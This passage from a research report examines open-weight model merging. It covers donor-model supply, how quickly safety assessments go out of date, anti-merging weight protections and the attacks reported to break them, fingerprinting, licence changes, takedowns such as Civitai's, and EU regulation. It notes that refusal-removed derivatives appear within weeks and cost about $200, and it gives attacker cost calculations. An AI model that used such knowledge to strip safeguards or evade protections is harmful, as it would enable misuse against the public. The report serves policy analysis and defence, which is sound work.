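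Reliable descriptions would make some of this testing unnecessary. But in Laufer and colleagues' data, a derivative's description was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives' descriptions contained wording that marked them as automatically generated.

People choosing a model often can't rely on other users' experience either. According to 华尔街见闻, 85.6% of the models on the Hub have had fewer than 200 downloads, and 1.5% of them account for 99.2% of all downloads. In March, Hugging Face put the share with fewer than 200 at only about half. New uploads can't explain the difference, because the Hub grew from 2.43 to 2.96 million models in the first seven months of the year. Even if nobody had downloaded any of the new ones, the share would have risen only to about 59%. The two reports must have counted differently. On either count, hundreds of thousands of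 possible donors have had so few users that there is little way to learn about them except by testing them.

Software agents may take over much of the work of merging models. An agent can choose donor models, write mergekit's settings file and read the scores unsupervised. That removes the human labour from a search for good merges, but somebody still has to pay for the computing. In September 2026, software that identified itself as an agent created about one in seven new repositories on the Hugging Face Hub. If September was an average month for the site, that comes to roughly 29,000 repositories, of which 6,500 were Spaces (small hosted applications). The rest were models and datasets, but there is no breakdown of how many were fine-tunes or merges.

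### What happens when a new base appears

Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in February 2026 and Qwen3.8-27B in August, with Qwen3.6 in between. Each new base starts with no fine-tuned versions to merge. Changes made to an older base usually transfer only to a very similar version, so most existing fine-tuned models remain useful for merging only with the base they were built on.

Useful donors for a single checkpoint therefore have limited time to accumulate. In the earlier example, a family with 100,000 derivatives had 0.3, 8 or 126 usable donors for one skill on one checkpoint, depending on the percentages assumed. At 195 a day, a family takes 513 days to add 100,000 derivatives. If new donors arrive at random, those figures imply the following waits.

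| | Strict | Middle | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a usable donor | 4.7 years | 64 days | 4 days |
| Average number in six months | 0.1 | 3 | 44 |
| Chance of at least one in six months | 10% | 94% | Nearly 100% |

In the middle case, someone interested in one skill would see about three suitable donors before the next major release. This estimate is based on each checkpoint having 5% of the family's derivatives. A popular new checkpoint might attract 25% for a while, which would raise the number of suitable donors to fourteen.

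Developers can still reuse their training data and code on the new base, as one did with Jackrong's Claude recipe, but that requires another training run. This hardly matters for a cheap adapter, but an expensive donor model may never be retrained on the new base.

Many people also keep using old bases. Of the 25 models with the most downloads in 2026, none came out that year and 13 dated from 2022. Much of that list consists of small utility models built into other software, but chat models also stay in use. In May 2026, Llama 2 7B was still among the ten models of its size with the most downloads since release, a measure that favours older models. Lambert and Brand found that Meta's Llama models still accounted for about 10% of new derivatives even though Meta had released few new models, so the pool of Llama donors for merging was still growing.

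Someone planning a merge may have to choose between an old base model with many donor models and a better one with few. Merging well-chosen donors typically adds a few points on a skill they share, so the old donors become unattractive if the new base is better by more than that. They stay useful longest for skills the new base lacks, such as a neglected language.

### How long does a safety assessment stay valid?

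Developers usually assess a model just before they release it, when no public donors for it exist. The findings about the released checkpoint remain true of that file, although better tests may later reveal abilities that the testers missed. But conclusions about what other people can do with the model go out of date as they modify it.

No published study seems to measure how quickly this happens, and the number of derivatives is a poor guide. Most of the 5,400 to 6,300 that Qwen gains in a month are irrelevant to any particular danger, and blending in more donors soon stops helping. The important event is the arrival of the first donor that adds a dangerous ability the assessment did not allow for. If such donors arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a day, the chance that none has appeared after t days is

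e^(−λt)

The chance falls to one half after 44 days if the average wait is 64 days, and after more than three years if the average wait is 4.7 years.

Refusal removal is probably among the fastest modifications to appear. 10a Labs counted about 338 new safety-modified originals a month, so a popular base model is likely to have one within weeks, if not days. An assessment that depends on the model refusing harmful requests may be out of date almost as soon as the weights are public. Donors with rare and expensive harmful skills should take much longer to appear, if anyone publishes them at all. An assessment that includes worst-case fine-tuning, like OpenAI's for gpt-oss, should also stay current longer, because the testers have already tried much of what a later donor might add.

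A new base model needs its own assessment, but its release doesn't end the risk from the old one. Qwen3.5's weights, and every donor trained from them, will still be available after most developers have moved on. Reassessing an old model when a much stronger donor appears would follow the risk more closely than a fixed expiry date. But somebody would have to notice that donor among about 200 new Qwen derivatives a day, most of which have short descriptions and hardly any users.

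## Could the supply of donor models be limited?

Even incomplete limits on the supply of donors could deter some attackers. For the earlier attacker, who values a capability at $50,000 and pays $1,000 to search, searching is worthwhile only if the chance of finding a suitable donor is above 2%. Cutting that chance from 5% to 1% would make the search unprofitable, as would keeping it at 5% and raising the cost of searching above $2,500. An attacker who would otherwise pay $300,000 for training is much harder to deter, because a $1,000 search breaks even at a chance of only 0.3%.

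### Weights that work but don't merge

A producer can alter a donor model so that it runs normally by itself but ruins a merge. Suppose a network multiplies a signal by 2 and then by 3, for a total factor of 6. The producer changes the two weights to 20 and 0.3, which keeps the total at 6. Averaging the altered network with the original gives weights of 11 and 1.65, so the merged network multiplies the signal by about 18 instead of 6.

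*Disrupting Model Merging* (2025) does this to language models with a method called PaRaMS. One part of a language model, attention, works out which earlier words matter for the next one, and it does so by multiplying two matrices, W_Q and W_K. PaRaMS picks a secret diagonal matrix A, which rescales each column by a different amount, and uses it so that the two changes cancel:

(W_Q A)(W_K A⁻¹)ᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

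It also shuffles the order of units in other layers, which has the same effect on a merge as the swapped units in the earlier two-unit example.

Six months later, *Model Unmerging* (2025) reported that an attacker could often undo PaRaMS and recover up to 95% of the performance. The paper proposed a stronger version, MergeLock. *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (2025) proposed a third method, MergeGuard, which starts during fine-tuning by spreading the important changes more evenly over the weights.

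In *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked all three and another method, MergeBarrier. They merged eight image donors, protecting one at a time, and measured the merged model's accuracy on the protected donor's task. The last row shows results for their own protection, ARF.

| Protection | Accuracy of the merge | After the attack |
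|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | |
| PaRaMS | 5.5% | 66.4% |
| MergeLock | 5.1% | 66.4% |
| MergeBarrier | 29.3% | 60.8% |
| MergeGuard | 34.0% | 50.6% |
| ARF | 4.6% | 27.4% |

The attack did not require knowing which protection a donor had. Combining PaRaMS, MergeLock and MergeBarrier hardly helped, since the attack still restored accuracy to 60.7%. Results were similar for donors built on Qwen2-7B, a language model. An unprotected merge averaged 49.1 on three tests of instruction following, mathematics and coding. MergeLock cut that average to 2.3, and the attack restored it to 49.0.

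ARF held up best, but only against an attack its own developers had designed. PaRaMS also looked strong until other people tried to break it, so ARF needs an independent test before anyone relies on it.

Protection only slightly lowers a donor model's performance when the model is used alone. The image donors averaged 88.8% without protection, 88.1% with ARF and 86.3% with MergeGuard. Protection does more harm to people who want to combine models for good reasons. When one of the eight donors was protected with MergeLock, the merged model's average over all eight tasks fell from 67.2% to about 5%. Someone who didn't know about the protection might spend days looking for the cause.

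PaRaMS and MergeLock also have to rewrite all of a model's weights, so they can't protect an adapter published separately. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) avoids this problem by training resistance to merging into the fine-tuned changes.

Even an unbreakable protection against merging would do little about dangerous donors, because the producer has to choose to apply it. A company may want to stop competitors from merging its model, but somebody who publishes a harmful donor for others to use has no reason to protect it. The protection also doesn't stop people from running the donor and training another model on its answers.

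### Fingerprints

A producer who can't prevent merging may still be able to detect it. For example, the producer can train the model to give an odd, prearranged answer to a secret question. If someone else's model gives the same answer, it probably contains the producer's weights.

Merging dilutes these fingerprints as it dilutes any other change. In *CTCC* (2025), fingerprints faded as the marked model's share of the merge fell, and one older type stopped working even at a share of 80%. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) put 1,024 fingerprints into Llama 3.1 8B and merged the marked model with other versions of Llama 3.1 8B. More than 60% of the fingerprints survived when the marked model made up at least half of the merge. That is enough for detection, because if 60% survive and the producer tries ten at random, the chance that none works is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in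 ten thousand.

The method in *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) still works when the marked model makes up a smaller share of the merge. It hides a message in the model using the kind of error correction that lets a scanner read a damaged QR code. At a 40% share, the message survived four merging methods, whereas several older fingerprints degraded sharply. At much lower shares the signal weakened, but the error correction could still repair it in the cases tested. In an equal merge of twelve donors, each has a share of about 8%.

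Other methods need no preparation because they look for traces left by training itself. *FNF* (2026) compares patterns of activity inside models and linked EvoLLM-JP-7B, one of Sakana AI's merges, to its three source models. *AttnDiff* (2026) compares models' attention patterns and found a similarity of at least 0.95 between a merge of the same three models and each of them.

Those scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because all three sources are fine-tunes of Mistral 7B, and fine-tunes of one base resemble each other whether or not anyone has merged them. A simple comparison of weights gave even higher similarities, above 0.998. To prove that someone used a particular donor, a method has to distinguish that donor from other fine-tunes of the same base.

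Fingerprints barely burden honest users, apart from the risk of a false accusation. But they only help a producer who wants to enforce terms and can query or download the merged model, which excludes a merge that a criminal keeps on their own computer.

### Licences

Producers can also forbid particular uses in a licence, but many developers ignore such terms or don't notice them. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 pairs of parent and derivative models and found that they differed in 15% of pairs (about 48,000). Most of the changes were from restrictive commercial licences to more open ones.

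Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who shares a derivative to pass on the same agreement, including its limits on sexually explicit content. Developers who replaced the Gemma licence chose Apache 2.0 or MIT most often, neither of which has such conditions. Others replaced licences that ban commercial use with ones that allow it.

Some of the 48,000 licence changes are allowed, because some licences let developers choose new terms. The original terms still apply when a derivative is labelled wrongly, but a later user who reads only the derivative's page won't know about them. Merging makes this worse. If 15% of donors had a changed licence, a merge of six would have a 62% chance of including at least one of them.

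Laufer and colleagues suggest that the demand for openness outweighs the fear of enforcement. Restrictive licences mainly burden companies with lawyers, which may avoid a donor whose terms are unclear. The prospect of breaching a contract is unlikely to deter an attacker who is planning a crime.

### Removing models from hosting sites

The best-documented removal was at Civitai, a site for sharing image generators and adapters, which used to host adapters that reproduce a real person's likeness. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) counted 221,304 adapters of all kinds by January 2025 and estimated that about 15% of them, roughly 33,000, were made to imitate real people. According to *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), users uploaded almost 2,400 such models in December 2024 alone, and a single user had uploaded 975 in total.

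In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. The site deleted at least 50,000 models, but it had given uploaders notice, and users organised to save copies first. By July, more than 5,000 of the deleted models were on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, which checked Wagner and Cetinic's list of deletions.

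At least a tenth of the models had therefore reappeared on Hugging Face alone within about two months. The true share is probably higher, since people may have put copies elsewhere or kept them privately. But the Hugging Face copies had names like "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name would not find them. The ban made the models harder to find for people who didn't already know where to look. Nobody seems to have measured how much it reduced their use.

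There is better before-and-after data on the images themselves. In the same month, MrDeepfakes, a large site for fake pornography of real people, shut down a week after the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing such images. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tracked three other sites for 48 weeks. They used posts in other pornographic genres to estimate what deepfake activity would have been without the two events. Actual activity stayed at or above the estimate on all three sites, with more new posts and requests.

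The study can't separate the effects of the law and the shutdown. Image generators may also have improved or spread during those months, which would increase the number of deepfake posts but not posts in other genres. On one site, the increase had started before either event. The researchers found no sign that the sites were taking material down, so the results reflect the announcement of a law more than its enforcement. Civitai's ban came in the same period and evidently didn't reduce activity enough to offset these influences.

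A removal is more likely to last if it comes early. If k people have downloaded a model and each independently has a chance u of uploading it again, the chance that at least one copy returns is

1 − (1 − u)ᵏ

If u is 0.1%, the chance is 2% after 20 downloads, 18% after 200 and almost 100% after 10,000. Most models on the Hub have had fewer than 200 downloads, so a site that found a dangerous donor quickly could probably remove it permanently. But organised users can raise u far above 0.1%, as the Civitai archivists show.

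Sites can also require users to identify themselves or ask for permission before downloading a model. Honest users then lose time and privacy, which matters to hobbyists who run models at home to keep their activity private. One approved user can still publish a copy without these restrictions. Broad removal rules also catch harmless models. Two of the deleted Civitai models that reappeared imitated Vladimir Putin, and some people would use those for satire.

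### European law

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the result. The modification has to change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk significantly. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether

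computation used for the modification > ⅓ × computation used to train the original

If pretraining the eight-billion-weight base took 8 × 10²³ operations, the middle of the earlier range, then the threshold is 2.7 × 10²³ operations. That is more than five trillion times the 4.8 × 10¹⁰ operations needed to merge two donors.

Counting the donors' own training would hardly change the result. For most models, the Commission counts only computation "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model", and it is unclear whether that includes training that other people did on the donors. Even if it does, a merge would need about 56,000 donors, each trained on 100 million tokens, to reach the threshold.

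The donors' training clearly counts in a separate test. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total, and the Commission includes the computation that went into any merged weights. The guidelines don't say how to count pretraining that the donors share. By the earlier estimate, pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. TNG's Chimera could stay below the threshold if TNG counted that once, but counting it for each parent would bring the total to 1.4 × 10²⁵. Counting it once makes more sense, because DeepSeek pretrained V3 only once.

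The threshold doesn't appear to have changed. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists the amendments that took effect in July 2026, and none concerns the threshold. The law firm dates the guidelines to July 2026, but the European Commission's page dates them to 18 July 2025 and lists no later version. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. However, the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to issue fines since August 2026.

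The European Commission deliberately set a high threshold for treating someone who modifies a model as a provider. Its *General FAQ* explains that this happens only in exceptional circumstances, so that most developers can build on existing models without heavy paperwork. Those who do cross the threshold need only document their own changes. Many hobbyists may fall outside the rules because the Act covers models supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

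Under the guidelines, checking the identities of a donor model's users can also involve less paperwork in Europe than restricting how they use it. A producer who releases a model under a free and open-source licence can skip some of the documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. A licence that forbids harmful uses doesn't qualify, because the Commission accepts only conditions such as giving credit and sharing on the same terms. But a producer can check users' identities without losing the exemption.

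### Rules based on purpose or behaviour

Other European rules depend on what a system is for, so they could apply to a merge even if it took very little computation. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, gives the example of a company that turns a general-purpose system into a tool for filtering job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with duties that start to apply in December 2027. These duties fall on whoever builds the recruitment tool, so they probably would not apply to a developer who only publishes a donor model suited to it. The EU's AI Office is preparing further guidance on modified systems.

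A ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 affects the supply of donor models more directly. According to Mayer Brown, it forbids placing AI systems on the EU market for the purpose of making child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers systems released without reasonable measures to prevent this. An adapter made for that purpose is an obvious target, though regulators may have to decide whether an adapter counts as a system. In early 2025, Britain's government proposed criminalising AI models optimised for making child sexual abuse material, which would directly cover donor models of that kind.

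Regulators could also judge a modified model by its behaviour. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) describes comparing the original and modified models' abilities or their answers to individual questions. It was written for the Commission's research service but doesn't represent the Commission's position. Comparing behaviour suits merges far better than counting computing operations, because a merge can change a model's scores a great deal with almost no computation. At $2 a test, checking all 38,000 merged language models on the Hub would cost about $76,000. But a cheap general test would miss most dangerous skills, and a serious one needs experts.

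In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) favour rules for original developers first, with voluntary guidance for everyone, and direct duties for people who modify models only where they can still raise risks to an unacceptable level. These people are numerous and scattered, and many know too little about the original model to judge its risks. The original developer knows more but can't predict every modification. Rules for original developers have limited effect on open weights, because a developer can't prevent changes to files that other people already hold. Developers can still test for likely changes before release, or decide not to release the weights.

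### Keeping supply open or limiting it

The strongest practical argument for an open supply is that limits would hurt outsiders most, because small teams often can't train replacements for missing donors as companies can. Limits would also hinder research. Hitit and colleagues needed 48 published fine-tunes to find out what random merges do, and nobody else could have checked their results if those models had been private.

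Defenders also need donor models, for instance to run the pre-release merging tests that Tse and colleagues recommend. Security staff sometimes need a model that will analyse an attack without refusing. Removing such models from public sites might inconvenience defenders more than criminals, who can keep private copies or pay someone to make another.

One argument for limiting supply is that the people harmed by a donor model have usually had no say in its publication. This is clearest for adapters that imitate real women, where open supply has little benefit and the victims are identifiable. Publication is also hard to reverse. If a site waits for proof that a donor has caused serious harm, thousands of people may already have copies. And if rules cover only the original developers, someone else can remove the safeguards those developers added.

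Limiting the supply of donor models achieves more when the donors are expensive to replace. Deleting models whose refusals have been removed prevents little, since anyone with $200 can make another. A site may still have good reasons to refuse to host some cheap models, such as deepfake adapters, but they will probably remain available elsewhere. Few people could replace a donor that cost $300,000 to train, so removing it early might keep most attackers from getting it. But it is hard to find such a donor in time, and a site that deleted every model it couldn't assess would also remove much of the useful supply.
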